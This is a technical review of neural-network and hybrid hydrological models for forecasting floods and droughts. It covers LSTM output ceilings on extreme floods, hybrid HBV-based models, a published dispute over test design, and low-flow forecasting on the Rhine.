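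Baste and colleagues found that most one-day design storms never reached the LSTM's memory. The input gate filtered them out, or the forget gate discarded most of the stored history. They give counts for the memory but not for the gates, so it isn't clear which gate matters more or how much this varies between rivers.

Longer storms gave the signal more time to accumulate. In three-day storms many more cells saturated, and the LSTM's peaks were much closer to the hybrid's. In five-day storms the peaks were closer still, although saturation didn't increase further. The five-day storms brought little more rain in total than the three-day storms, so each day was less extreme. The network's response is therefore least credible for a single day of torrential rain. Such storms matter a great deal in Switzerland. Baste and colleagues cite a study of 100 Swiss catchments in which rain in the few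 days before a flood was the main trigger, and rain in the preceding weeks had only a weak effect.

### How realistic the storms were

The experiment changed only the rain and kept the temperature, sunshine and snow measured on the original day, although these would probably differ between a day with 300 mm of rain and one with 60 mm. Replacing only days that were already very wet reduces this mismatch but doesn't remove it. Baste and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the LSTM's response to an extreme storm from its response to an unfamiliar combination of inputs.

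Another problem is that the models had trained on rainfall averaged over each catchment, whereas the design values apply to a single station. The heaviest rain at one point is usually more than the average over the surrounding area, so a 300-year storm at a station, applied to a whole catchment, is probably rarer than once in 300 years. This affects the size of the storms more than the main finding, which is that the LSTM's predicted flow levels off as rain increases. The storm behind the 60 mm output brought only 30% more rain than the wettest training day, which had 234 mm.

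The *HydroTuring* benchmark separately found the same weakness in a network trained for global forecasting. The network's publicly released weights come from the line of models behind Google's global flood forecasts. One probe multiplies the largest storm in a generated weather record by up to ten. The network turned only 35 mm (7%) of 526 mm of added rain into runoff, although the soil of the invented catchment could hold only 320 mm. A simple model that exactly conserves water turned 56 to 100% of the added rain into runoff. In another probe, adding a 120 mm storm left the simulated river slightly lower on a later day than without it.

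The network did respond correctly to wet ground, producing 16.4 mm more runoff from a 60 mm storm when the catchment was wetter beforehand. But the catchment was artificial, with many of its attributes set to training-data averages, and the benchmark can't always distinguish violations of physics from the effects of distribution shift. The benchmark also ran the released weights on substitute inputs instead of testing the complete forecasting system.

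### Larger networks and more rivers

The most direct way to raise the ceiling is to add cells, since each one adds a weight to the sum. That holds for a network with random weights. Klotz, Baste and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between theoretical maximum prediction limits of the LSTM*, point out that training makes the relation between size and ceiling more complicated. Baste and colleagues' results for one-day storms illustrate this:

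| Training data | Cells | Ceiling (mm a day) | Highest output (mm a day) | Largest training flow (mm a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 64 | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| Switzerland | 256 | 120 | 76 | 183 |
| Switzerland and US | 64 | 115 | 84 | 299 |
| Switzerland and US | 256 | 193 | 110 | 299 |

Using four times as many cells raised the ceiling by 64% but the highest output by only 27%. Adding 531 US catchments without adding cells raised the highest output by 40%, even though those networks used fewer types of input. Together the two changes brought the ceiling above the largest Swiss flood, but the highest output was still only 60% of that flood and 37% of the largest US one. The predicted flow also kept levelling off as rain increased. More data and larger networks help with more floods by shifting the point where this happens, but a large enough storm will still reach the limit.

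### Giving floods more weight in training

Another approach is to make errors on floods more expensive. Baste and colleagues trained five more LSTMs with a term for the single largest error:

$$\mathrm{MSE}^{+} = \mathrm{MSE} + 0.2 \cdot \max\left[(Q_{\mathrm{obs}} - Q_{\mathrm{sim}})^2\right]$$

Here MSE is the mean squared error. The ceiling rose from 73 to 101 or 110 mm a day (the paper gives both figures), but the forecasts barely changed. In the three most responsive 300-year storms, the peaks went from 48, 43 and 60 mm to 53, 44 and 63 mm. Median NSE fell from 0.84 to 0.75, a large loss of accuracy for an increase of a few millimetres.

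Oversampling has a similar effect. The modeller repeats flood events in the training data, so an event that appears five times counts five times as much in the total error. Martel, Arsenault and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the ability of LSTM-based hydrological models to simulate streamflow time series*, compared oversampling with other ways of improving simulated flood peaks on 88 catchments in Quebec. The other methods were adding more weather variables, adding data from a large set of "donor" catchments, using attention (a mechanism that lets a network weigh different days of the input directly), and adding the simulated flow of HYDROTEL, a distributed hydrological model, as an input. They also combined some of these methods in a single network. For each catchment they trained on the others, as if the river had no gauge.

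On peaks of the size found in a normal record, a simple LSTM did about as well as HYDROTEL, and LSTMs combined with a hydrological model did better. The study tested the models on ungauged rivers, not on floods larger than any in the training data. Even an LSTM that receives a hydrological model's flow as an extra input has a ceiling on the flow it can predict, if its output is computed from hidden values between −1 and 1.

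### Replacing the functions that level off

The bounds on $\tanh$ and $\sigma$ limit the LSTM's forecasts, but they also help make it trainable. When Baste and colleagues replaced the $\tanh$ on the memory with softplus, which rises without limit, training became unstable. With softplus, numbers in the memory can grow from day to day, and so can the corrections to the weights, until training breaks down.

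They also tried the sLSTM, a newer variant in which exponential functions replace $\sigma$ in the input and forget gates. Extreme rain can then have a very large weight. To keep the numbers manageable, the network tracks a second quantity $n_t$ and divides by it:

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,z_t, \qquad n_t = f_t\,n_{t-1} + i_t, \qquad h_t = o_t\,\frac{c_t}{n_t}$$

The new information $z_t$ still comes from a $\tanh$ and lies between −1 and 1. Because $c_t$ and $n_t$ build up with the same weights, their ratio is a weighted average of past values of $z_t$. An extreme day can dominate this average, but the average still lies between −1 and 1. The hidden values therefore have the same bounds as before, and the ceiling formula still applies.

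The sLSTM did worse than the ordinary LSTM. Its ceiling was 66 mm a day, its peaks in the same three storms were 40, 36 and 52 mm, and its median NSE was 0.78. Baste and colleagues didn't explore many settings for these alternatives, so the results don't rule out a better design, but they suggest that replacing one function isn't enough.

### Forecasting a range of flows

Forecasts that minimize squared error can also underestimate floods because the same rainfall data can precede very different flows. Suppose that on days with identical rainfall data the river reaches 40 mm half of the time and 120 mm the other half, because the gauges miss part of the storm or the soil differs in ways the data don't show. The single forecast with the smallest squared error is 80 mm, which is correct on average but 40 mm too low in every flood, and raising the ceiling would not change it.

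A network can output a probability distribution instead. *The need for uncertainty* (Baste et al., 2026) compared three such LSTMs with an ordinary one on Swiss rivers. For the highest 0.1% of flows, the ordinary LSTM's forecasts were too low more than 90% of the time. The upper bound of the probabilistic forecasts, the 99th percentile, covered 67% of those flows. The mean of the distribution, used as a single forecast, scored no better on NSE than the ordinary LSTM.

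The test selects days for their high flows, so even a perfectly calibrated forecast would have more than 1% of these flows above its 99th percentile. Still, a third of the most extreme flows were above that bound, which is meant to be exceeded on one day in a hundred. The reviewers Sandeep Poudel and Scott Steinschneider commented that most extremes remained out of reach and that the saturation problem persisted. Frame, who also reviewed the paper, noted that none of the three methods sufficiently captured the most extreme events.

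The paper also trains a second network to turn the distribution into warning levels, with a reward of 100 for the right level and a penalty of 5,000 for a level that is too low. This network beat fixed rules such as always using the 99th percentile. Poudel and Steinschneider were not convinced that it improved on choosing a better fixed percentile.

In *QDeepGR4J*, Kapoor and Chandra (2025) use extreme-value statistics, the methods behind flood-frequency curves. They train separate networks for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of flow on Australian rivers, with the simulated soil store of the conceptual model GR4J as an additional input. For the 95th percentile, a forecast 10 mm too low adds 9.5 to the training loss and one 10 mm too high adds 0.5, so training pushes the forecast upwards. They then combine the predicted range with a generalised extreme value distribution to rate flood risk.

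Their method produced more accurate forecasts and better uncertainty ranges than the deep learning models they compared it with, and they consider it suitable for early warnings. But this kind of upper bound is higher than the actual flow on about 95% of days, so a forecaster who warns whenever it crosses the flood level will also give false alarms. The extreme-value distribution helps interpret the forecast, but it doesn't change how the networks respond to rain.

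## Hybrid models, tested on withheld floods and across the United States

In the Swiss experiment with artificial storms, a hybrid model's predicted flow kept increasing with the rain after the LSTM's had levelled off. The hybrid also contains an LSTM with the same bounded functions, but uses it only to set the parameters of a water-balance model, which computes the flow.

### From weather and catchment traits to parameters

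The main flood tests of hybrids use the equations of HBV, the Scandinavian conceptual model. HBV keeps water in a snowpack, a soil store and two groundwater stores, an upper and a lower one. Each day rain and snowmelt, $W$, reach the soil, and part of that water, $R$, drains through to the upper store:

$$R = W\left(\frac{S}{F}\right)^{\beta}$$

Here $S$ is the water in the soil, $F$ is the most it can hold, and $\beta$ controls how sharply drainage increases as the soil fills. Suppose $F$ is 200 mm, $\beta$ is 2, and a storm brings 40 mm of rain. If the soil holds 100 mm, 25% of the rain (10 mm) drains through. If it holds 180 mm, 81% (about 32 mm) drains through.

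The upper store releases a set share of its water to the river each day, plus a further share of any water above a threshold. It also leaks into the lower store, which drains much more slowly. The model then spreads the total over the following days to allow for the time water takes to reach the gauge.

In a hybrid, an LSTM supplies the parameters of these equations, as Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct hydrologic response patterns and trends worldwide revealed by physics-embedded learning*, write in two lines:

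$$\theta = \mathrm{LSTM}(x, A), \qquad Q = \mathrm{HBV}(\theta, x)$$

Here $x$ is the weather, $A$ is the description of the catchment, $\theta$ is the set of parameters and $Q$ is the flow. The network uses the weather to choose parameters, and HBV uses it as the water it must account for. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each parameter, and the program scales it to that parameter's fixed range, such as 50 to 1,000 mm for the soil's capacity.

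The most widely tested design comes from *Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models with physical outputs* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2022). Because soils and slopes vary within a catchment, it runs sixteen copies of HBV, each with its own parameters, and averages their flows. In the version that Acuña Espinoza and colleagues tested, each copy has 13 parameters and the travel-time step has two, so the network produces 210 numbers. Two of each copy's parameters, $\beta$ and one that governs evaporation, can change every day, and the other eleven stay constant.

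### Sending the error back through the equations

Nobody can measure most of these parameters in the field, so there are no correct values to train the network on. The only training target is the flow measured at the gauge. Training therefore has to calculate how each network weight affects the simulated flow through HBV.

A single store is enough to show the method. It holds $S = 100$ mm and releases a share $k$ of it each day, so the flow is $Q = kS$. The network outputs a number $z$, and the program converts it to a share between 0.05 and 0.65:

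$$k = 0.05 + 0.6\,\sigma(z)$$

If $z = 0$, then $\sigma(z) = 0.5$, $k = 0.35$ and the flow is 35 mm. Suppose the gauge measured 45 mm. The squared error is 100, and the chain rule gives its slope with respect to the network's output:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = 2(Q - Q_{\mathrm{obs}}) \times S \times 0.6 \times \sigma(z)\left(1-\sigma(z)\right) = 2(-10) \times 100 \times 0.6 \times 0.25 = -300$$

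The negative sign means a larger $z$ would reduce the error. With a step size of 0.001, training moves $z$ from 0 to 0.3. The share rises to 0.395, the flow rises to 39.5 mm, and the miss shrinks from 10 mm to 5.5 mm. In a real hybrid, the same chain of derivatives extends from $z$ to every weight of the network. It also extends back through time, because yesterday's parameters affect how much water is in the store today.

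Software libraries such as PyTorch record each operation and apply the chain rule automatically. Hydrologists call models of this kind differentiable because the library can compute a slope for every step, including the water balance. After training, a forecaster can use the same slopes to correct the model's water stores or the weather data when a new gauge reading arrives. *Update hydrological states or meteorological forcings?* (2025) compares these two options.

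One network covers all the rivers, so it has to derive each river's parameters from its weather and catchment traits. Earlier attempts to predict parameters from catchment traits usually gave worse results than calibrating each river separately. The best of these had a median NSE of 0.53, according to Feng and colleagues. Their hybrid reached 0.715 on US catchments, compared with 0.72 for an LSTM.

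### Stores without a limit

A hybrid's network still has limits, since every parameter stays within its range, but HBV's groundwater stores have no maximum. If the soil is full and the upper store releases 40% of its water in a day, a 100 mm storm produces 40 mm of flow on the first day, a 200 mm storm 80 mm and a 1,000 mm storm 400 mm. The rest of the water stays in the model and comes out later. Shen's group at Penn State, which developed the design, says the bounded functions inside LSTMs are one reason they underestimate extreme floods and presents hybrids as a way around this, for example in *Improving Operational Extreme Flood Forecasting and Climate Change Impact Assessment* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

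A hybrid can therefore produce large flows, but they may not be the right size. The mass-conserving LSTM also has no prediction ceiling, yet it did worse than the plain LSTM on the highest flows in US catchments. The fixed ranges of the hybrid's parameters can also cause errors. If a steep catchment sends 80% of a storm's rain into the river within a day, but the parameters allow at most 50%, the forecast will be too low, and the error will grow with the size of the storm.

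### A near tie on withheld floods

The withheld-flood test by Acuña Espinoza and colleagues also included the sixteen-copy hybrid. The LSTM's forecast was the median of five networks with different random starting values, while the hybrid used a single network.

The hybrid's median NSE over the test years was 0.71, between HBV's 0.64 and the LSTM's 0.75. The team extracted 17,580 flood peaks, about five per catchment-year, and compared peak errors by return period. The LSTM did slightly better than the hybrid on peaks up to the 25-year level, and the two were about equal on rarer floods. When the team repeated the training from different starting values, the hybrid had the lower median error in seven of the 14 comparisons for floods above the 25-year level, the LSTM had it in three, and four were ties. The differences between the models were smaller than the differences between runs of the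 same model.

The two models had similar averages but failed in different ways. The LSTM's ceiling was 83.9 mm a day, and its highest output was 78.9 mm. The ceiling hurt its predictions most in the rainy Pacific Northwest. Seven of the ten rivers there with the largest errors on floods above the 100-year level had floods higher than the ceiling, which the network could not have predicted from any rainfall input. The hybrid did better in that region. The test made the problem worse, though, because a network that trains only on small floods ends up with a low ceiling. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues expect the ceiling to affect only a few gauges when a model trains on all available data, but they still consider any ceiling undesirable in a model that engineers might use for a 1,000-year flood.

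The hybrid also underestimated the largest floods, and the team traced the reasons in four of the most extreme events. On two of the rivers, the simulated peak was much too low even though at least about as much rain fell as later passed the gauge. HBV sends all the water through stores that release it gradually, which flattens a sudden peak. The network could in principle adjust $\beta$ to speed up the flow, but during intense storms $\beta$ had already reached the end of its permitted range.

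On the other two rivers, both in Oregon, the hybrid's equations kept its forecasts too low. More water passed the river gauges than the rainfall data contained. The rain gauges may have missed part of the storm, and the hybrid, like the mass-conserving LSTM, could not make up the difference. Or the extra water may have come from melting snow that HBV's snow equations failed to release.

### The argument over the fair split

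In August 2024, Chaopeng Shen, who leads the Penn State group, commented on the manuscript by Acuña Espinoza and colleagues in the journal's public discussion. He reported that his group's version of the hybrid had beaten the LSTM in nearly every return-period class, and argued that several choices in the comparison favoured the LSTM.

The main argument was about which years to test on. Acuña Espinoza's team picked test years from the whole record, 1980 to 2014, so a test year could fall between training years. Shen considered this closer to interpolation because the LSTM had trained on years both before and after each flood. His group trained on October 1995 to September 2014, leaving out years with floods above the 5-year level, and tested on the continuous period from October 1980 to September 1995. He said the LSTM fell further behind the hybrid in this harder test.

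Acuña Espinoza (2024) replied in *Response to CC1* that the year-long buffer between training and test years prevents any data leakage, and asked how training on the low-flow years 1999 and 2003 could help a model predict an extreme flood in 2001.

This deals well with leakage. Training on years both before and after the test years could still help a little if a river changes slowly, for instance because forest grows back or the gauge drifts. But people have altered the rivers in this data set relatively little, and a hybrid's network would benefit from the same information. Shen's split is closer to how an agency uses a model, because the whole test period lies outside the training period. It doesn't reproduce a forecast of the future either, since the test years come before the training years. Both splits keep floods above the 5-year level out of training, which matters most for extrapolation.

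Shen thought it unfair to compare five LSTMs with one hybrid, and said the sixteen copies of HBV are comparable to the cells inside a single LSTM. Acuña Espinoza disagreed and counted the copies as an ensemble. Averaging several networks usually raises NSE, so it may account for some of the gap between 0.75 and 0.71, but its effect on the rarest floods is less clear. Acuña Espinoza also found that the Penn State code scaled the weather inputs with averages from the whole record, including the test years, and passed test-year weather through the hybrid during training. The code did not use flows from those years to compute the training error, so any advantage was probably small.

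Late in the exchange, Acuña Espinoza's team put its median peak errors for the hybrid next to those from Shen's version of the same design:

| Return period of the flood | Hybrid, Acuña Espinoza's team | Hybrid, Shen's group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 25 years | 46% | 45% |
| 25 to 50 years | 53% | 51% |
| 50 to 100 years | 57% | 54% |
| More than 100 years | 58% | 55% |

Shen pointed out that his hybrid had beaten the LSTM above the 25-year level with every random starting value he tried, which is a reasonable sign of a real advantage. But the advantage is only a few percentage points, and the best model still missed a typical 100-year flood by more than half. One LSTM run from Acuña Espinoza's team had median errors of 51% for floods with return periods of 25 to 50 years and 56% for those above 100 years, almost the same as Shen's hybrid.

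Shen's group published its own test in *Physics-Informed, Differentiable Hydrologic Models for Capturing Unseen Extreme Events* (Song, Sawadekar and colleagues, 2026), which compares the LSTM with the 2022 hybrid and a newer version, δHBV1.1p. Jonathan Frame, who led the original withheld-flood test, is a co-author. According to the group's code page, MHPI's *δHBV1.1p-hydroDL*, the newer hybrid outperformed the LSTM on floods with return periods of 5 years or more, and its lead grew as the floods became rarer, with a median NSE 0.06 higher and lower peak errors for 80% of the floods with return periods of 50 years or more.

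The choice of training error, or loss function, affected the newer hybrid more than it affected the LSTM. Letting more of the hybrid's parameters change from day to day also improved its results on extremes, without making it worse on rivers it hadn't trained on. The hybrid's results therefore depend a good deal on its setup and training, which helps explain how two teams could start from the same equations and reach different conclusions. The version with the clear lead is also better tuned than the one in the 2025 comparison. Song and colleagues hypothesize that the water balance and the simple release rules reduce the underestimation of peaks.

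Both teams have a stake in the outcome. Shen co-authored the 2022 hybrid and every favourable test of it described here, while Frederik Kratzert and Martin Gauch, who worked with Acuña Espinoza, developed some of the most widely used LSTMs for river flow. Both sets of results are consistent with a well-tuned hybrid having a small advantage on floods above the 25- or 50-year level.

### Hourly floods across the United States

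Daily averages hide many deadly floods. In July 2025, intense overnight rain on small, steep catchments in the Texas Hill Country turned the Guadalupe River from low flow to a destructive flood within hours, and part of the affected river system had no gauge. Yang and colleagues, also from Shen's group, cite that flood as a reason for building an hourly hybrid model for the whole country.

Their model divides the 48 adjoining US states into more than 800,000 small areas, with a median size of 7.2 square kilometres, each with its own stretch of river. One network sets the HBV parameters of each area from its weather, soil, plants and terrain. Another sets the properties of the river channels, such as their roughness. A daily version of HBV runs for 351 days to fill the stores, and an hourly version then starts from those stores and runs for two weeks. The runoff moves down the river network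 at a speed that depends on the flow, so a large flood travels faster than a small one. Training passes the error at each gauge back through the channel and HBV equations to adjust both networks.

The team trained on 1991 to 2003, used 2004 to 2008 to make choices about the model, and tested on 2009 to 2018. These are the results at 2,831 gauges:

| | Hourly hybrid | National Water Model 3.0 | LSTM-TRoute |
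|---|---|---|---|
| Median hourly NSE | 0.683 | 0.461 | 0.359 |
| Median KGE | 0.719 | 0.591 | not stated |
| Median error in total volume | 10.2% | 15.3% | not stated |

LSTM-TRoute is an operational US system that passes the output of LSTMs to a river-routing program. Its errors in the timing of flood peaks were typically 4.5 to 6 hours, compared with 7 to 8 hours for the National Water Model.

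The team counted a 50-year or rarer flood as captured if the simulated peak was within 20% of the observed peak's size and within three hours of its timing. The hybrid captured 33% more of these floods than the National Water Model and 159% more than LSTM-TRoute, which captured about half as many as the National Water Model. With looser limits of 30% and five hours, the hybrid's lead over the National Water Model fell to about 20%.

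The count includes only floods that at least one of the models captured, so the 33% compares the models with each other and isn't the share of all rare floods that the hybrid would catch. The models also ran on an analysis of observed rainfall, whereas a real warning depends on forecast rain, which adds errors, as the Ahr flood showed.

The comparison with the National Water Model is probably not quite even. Government staff calibrate that model on a subset of catchments and copy the parameters to similar ones, whereas the hybrid trained on earlier data from the same gauges the team used to test it. Better use of the available gauges is one of the hybrid's advantages, but it is little evidence of how either model performs on a river without a gauge. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested the hybrid on ungauged rivers, which make up most of the 800,000 stretches. The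 National Water Model, on the other hand, includes reservoirs, which the hybrid doesn't.

### Where an LSTM matches the average but misses the peaks

LSTM-TRoute is also a weak opponent. On 492 small catchments from CAMELS, its median NSE was only 0.457, so the 159% reflects the weakness of one operational system. An hourly research LSTM that Gauch and colleagues published in 2021 is a better test of what LSTMs can do. For this comparison, Yang and colleagues retrained the hybrid on the small catchments only:

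| Median scores on 492 small catchments | Rainfall data | NSE | Error in highest 2% of flows | Error in lowest 30% of flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly hybrid | AORC | 0.710 | 13.4% | 51.4% |
| Research LSTM | NLDAS | 0.726 | 16.8% | 37.6% |
| National Water Model 3.0 | AORC | 0.545 | 17.1% | 43.2% |
| LSTM-TRoute | AORC | 0.457 | 37.9% | 66.7% |

The research LSTM matches the hybrid's NSE and is clearly better at low flows, which matter in a drought, but the hybrid does better on high flows. For floods above the 100-year level, the hybrid's typical peak error was about 39%, 34% lower than the LSTM's, and its typical timing error was 3 hours, compared with 5.5 for the LSTM.

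The hybrid's rainfall dataset, AORC, has grid cells 1 km wide, whereas the LSTM's NLDAS cells are about 12 km wide and can smooth out an intense storm over a small catchment. The hybrid also received the rain for each small area separately, while the LSTM received one average for the whole catchment. Both differences would help the hybrid most on sudden, local floods, where it did best. Retraining the research LSTM on AORC would show how much of the 34% remains, but Yang and colleagues compared their model with simulations the LSTM's developers had already released.

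The return periods are uncertain too. The team included gauges with as few as ten years of suitable data and fitted a curve to three peaks per year, so a flood's rating as a 100-year event could be based on only 30 peaks. The test also did not withhold rare floods from training. Thirteen training years on 492 rivers should include about 64 floods above the 100-year level, and both models could train on them. The hybrid therefore made fewer large errors on rare floods when the pooled data already included similar ones. This is useful for a forecasting agency but is weaker evidence about how the hybrid would perform on unprecedented floods.

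### What the equations leave out

In HBV, water runs off when the ground is wet. The model has no equation for rain that falls faster than dry soil can absorb it, which can cause much of the flooding in dry country. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues found that the LSTM beat the hybrid on rivers in the dry centre of the United States, especially for floods between the 5-year and 50-year levels, and they attribute this to the missing process. The LSTM has no fixed rule for runoff, so it can learn either response from the data.

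The problem is worse at hourly resolution. Suppose, for example, that soil can absorb 20 mm of rain an hour. If 60 mm falls evenly over a day, it all soaks in, but if it falls within one hour, 40 mm runs off at once. A daily model receives the same 60 mm total in both cases.

Yang and colleagues therefore added a process for intense rain to their hourly model, along with a faster release of water from wet ground. The additions reduced peak errors in every return-period class, most of all for sharp floods in small, dry catchments. In several extreme storms on small headwater rivers, the version without them produced far too little water. Yet the median NSE barely moved:

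| Hourly hybrid on 492 small catchments | Without the fast-runoff additions | With them |
|---|---|---|
| NSE | 0.706 | 0.710 |
| KGE | 0.744 | 0.736 |
| Error in total volume | 10.6% | 12.4% |
| Error in highest 2% of flows | 14.0% | 13.4% |

A modeller who looked only at KGE or total volume would have dropped the additions. This comparison is cleaner than the one with the LSTM because the two versions share the same rainfall data and training years. It supports the team's claim that the missing process matters for floods. It also shows how much a hybrid depends on its designers including the right process, since training can adjust the parameters of an equation but can't add a new one.

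The added process did not fix the model's poor performance in dry catchments. Across the 2,831 gauges, median NSE was 0.729 in humid catchments and 0.343 in the driest ones. It was also lower where more of the precipitation falls as snow. Yang and colleagues attribute the weak results to errors in the rainfall data and to simplified equations for snow and infiltration. Letting the speed of flood waves vary with the flow, instead of keeping it constant, raised median NSE from 0.546 to 0.668 on rivers draining more than 10,000 square kilometres, but made almost no difference on small catchments. The team left out rivers draining more than 50,000 square kilometres because they required too much computation.

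Conserving water doesn't guarantee a realistic response either. The daily hybrid that Yang and colleagues extended is one of 32 models in the *HydroTuring* benchmark. Of the 28 models with results on at least five of its tests, only three reference models that conserve water exactly passed all of them, so the hybrid failed at least one. Process-based models passed 76% of their tests, and models with a learned component passed 74%. Most failures were unrealistic responses to a changed input or water stores outside their physical range, rather than errors in the long-term water balance.

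### How much the equations contribute

Several results suggest that a hybrid's network contributes more to its accuracy than its equations do, which casts doubt on the idea that hybrids extrapolate well because of their equations. Xia points out that most of the hybrid's gain over plain HBV comes from running sixteen copies of HBV. With parameters that stay constant over time, sixteen copies reached a median NSE of 0.71 on US rivers and one copy reached 0.63. Letting the network change parameters daily added only 0.018. In an earlier study by Acuña Espinoza's team, cited by Xia, hybrids with deliberately damaged equations fitted the data almost as well as intact ones.

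In *When physics gets in the way*, Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect directly on British rivers. They let an LSTM change the parameters of conceptual models over time and used entropy, which is higher when values are more varied and harder to predict, to measure how much it changed them. If the equations describe a catchment well, the network should need few adjustments and the entropy should be low. High entropy suggests that the network is compensating for equations that don't fit.

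They found that the accuracy came mainly from the network. The equations often added very little, and sometimes made the prediction harder than it was for an LSTM alone. The network could also bypass part of the structure by setting some parameters to constant values at which they had no effect, or by varying them in a way that cancelled out a store.

This is a serious problem for interpreting a hybrid's soil store as the real soil. Its importance for floods is less certain, because Álvarez Chaves and colleagues studied flow in general, not floods larger than those in training. Even if the network has worked around a store, the remaining equations still pass on the extra water from a larger storm. But the share that reaches the river on the first day then depends on parameters that the network learned to compensate for errors in ordinary weather. In the largest storms it may be unable to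 adjust them any further, as with $\beta$ in the withheld floods.

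## How learned river models respond to drought and warming

Floods are hard for a learned model when they bring more water than its training data contain. In a drought or a warmer climate, each day's rain and temperature may be ordinary, but the dry weather lasts longer or the inputs combine differently than in the training data. *Symptoms of performance degradation during multi-annual drought* describes how conceptual models simulated too much water in Australia's Millennium Drought. Hydrologists have run fewer such tests on neural networks, with mixed results.

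### Trained in wet years, tested in dry ones

Clark, Lerat and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for monthly rainfall–runoff modelling*, compared LSTMs with a conceptual model, WAPABA, on monthly flow in almost 500 Australian catchments, over a period that ran from a wet phase into a prolonged drought. The LSTMs matched or beat WAPABA in more than two-thirds of the catchments and had less trouble with conditions outside their training data. This is good evidence that a network does no worse than a conceptual model when the climate dries, but weaker evidence that either forecasts droughts well, because one model can outperform the other while both overestimate flow.

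Behfar, Booij and Nourani (2024), in *Assessing rainfall-runoff models for climate change*, found the opposite ranking. They ran ordinary and differential split-sample tests on two conceptual models, an older type of machine-learning model and a deep learning model. All four captured the response to rain, but the conceptual models did better in the differential test. Combining the conceptual models with the older machine-learning model improved performance by up to 22% in calibration and 35% in verification.

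Another test is whether a model reproduces a river's long-term change. Feng, Beck and colleagues (2023) ran this test on hybrids and an LSTM for US rivers in *The suitability of differentiable, physics-informed machine learning hydrologic models for ungauged regions*. For each year from 1989 to 1999 they took a river's mean, high, median and low flow, fitted a trend to the yearly values, and compared it with the trend at the gauge. On rivers left out of training at random, the hybrids matched the LSTM on trends in mean and high flow but did worse on low flow. When the team left out a whole region, the hybrids did better than the LSTM, most clearly on trends in mean and high flow. Ten yearly values give only a rough estimate of a trend, but the hybrids' weakness on low flow fits the hourly US comparison, where a research LSTM had the smaller low-flow error.

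A network trained on many rivers has few examples from always-dry catchments to help it predict a river that is drying out. Feng, Beck and colleagues assembled 3,753 catchments worldwide for *Deep Dive into Hydrologic Simulations at Global Scale*, and only 109 were arid. Always-dry catchments also differ from a catchment in its tenth dry year. Their plants and groundwater have had centuries to adjust to low rainfall, while the newly dry catchment still has the vegetation of a wetter climate and a falling water table.

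### Why low flow is a different problem

The prediction ceiling limits the largest floods an LSTM can forecast but does not affect its forecasts of low flows, which cause two other difficulties.

Ordinary training gives low flows almost no weight. If a river carries 0.2 mm a day and the model simulates 0.4, the forecast is double the true flow, yet the squared error is only 0.04. Missing a flood by 10 mm gives a squared error of 100, which is 2,500 times as much. Modellers often train on the logarithm of flow to correct this, though it makes flood forecasts somewhat less accurate.

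The second difficulty is limited memory. The LSTMs in the US flood tests start each forecast with an empty memory and process only the previous 365 days of weather. If those 365 days are identical, the forecast is the same whether they follow one dry year or nine. A real river can carry much less water after the nine dry years, and conceptual models whose soil store empties every summer don't reproduce this difference either.

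Lees, Buechel and colleagues (2021) found in *Benchmarking data-driven rainfall–runoff models in Great Britain* that LSTMs beat four conceptual models overall but still had difficulty in south-east England. They attributed the difficulty partly to groundwater processes and water abstraction, which the networks had not learned from weather data.

A hybrid's groundwater store can in principle carry the effects of past weather for years, but its training may not make use of this. Feng and colleagues trained their US hybrids on two-year sequences, using the first year only to fill the stores. If a store drains with a time constant of five years, $e^{-1/5}$, or 82%, of any error in its starting level remains after that first year. Training then adjusts the network using simulated flows that depend on a wrong groundwater level. This may partly explain the hybrids' poor low-flow trends, although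 the study didn't test it.

Longer input sequences would help only if the record contained enough long droughts to learn from. Fifteen years of data from one region may include a single multi-year drought, and neighbouring rivers all share the same one. An easier remedy is to give the network the river's recent measured flow. After weeks without rain, that flow indicates how much groundwater is left.

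### Forecasting low flow on the Rhine

The Rhine enters the Netherlands at Lobith, and Dutch water managers ration river water when the flow there drops below a threshold. The threshold is 1,000 m³/s from September to April and rises to 1,400 m³/s in May. Shipping companies need about two weeks' notice of low flows, and water managers need several weeks or months. *Operational low-flow forecasting using LSTMs* (2024) tested forecasts of up to 46 days.

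The model joins two LSTMs. The first processes 270 days of past weather and measured flow and passes its memory to the second, which processes the weather forecast. A final layer outputs all 46 days at once. The Alps supply most of the water in summer and the lower tributaries supply most of it in winter, so the network received separate weather data for eight parts of the basin. This clearly improved the forecasts.

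The best short-range version predicted the change in flow from one day to the next. Its first-day forecasts were off by an average of 25 m³/s, or 2%. But its forecast for day 30 adds up 30 predicted changes, along with their errors. A version that predicted flow directly matched its accuracy at 21 days ahead with one set of weather data and at about 11 days ahead with another.

The study then compared the day-to-day version with wflow_sbm, a process-based model of the Rhine, in simulated operation. Both ran on 51 versions of a seasonal weather forecast, issued on the first of each month from October 2017 to April 2022. The network trained on 1979 to 2013. Averaged over the range of possible flows, its forecasts in the low-flow season were typically more accurate at every lead time. The study also scored a simpler yes-or-no forecast, which predicted low flow if at least half of the 51 versions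 fell below the Dutch threshold. The score was

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of low-flow warnings that proved right and $R$ is the share of low-flow days that the model warned of.

| Days ahead | Better at forecasting low-flow days |
|---|---|
| 1 to 11 | LSTM |
| 11 to 21 | wflow_sbm, or equal |
| 21 to 31 | LSTM, slightly |
| More than 31 | wflow_sbm |

The long-range lead of the process-based model, wflow_sbm, may come from its continuous simulation of groundwater, but the experiment can't confirm this. The comparison used the version of the network whose errors add up from day to day, trained on the weather data with which that version lost its advantage soonest. The study also used only one input length. The network did have the advantage of starting from the measured flow, whereas wflow_sbm did not use the latest gauge readings to correct its flow. In the forecast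 issued on 1 August 2018, during a severe drought, wflow_sbm began with the wrong flow and later predicted too little water, while all 46 observed flows lay in the middle third of the network's range.

These results come from 25 forecasts in the low-flow season, issued over four summers and one April, and 2018 was the only year with a severe drought. The network had not trained on the 2018 drought, but its training years included the drought of 2003, so the 2018 drought may not have been worse than any in its training record.

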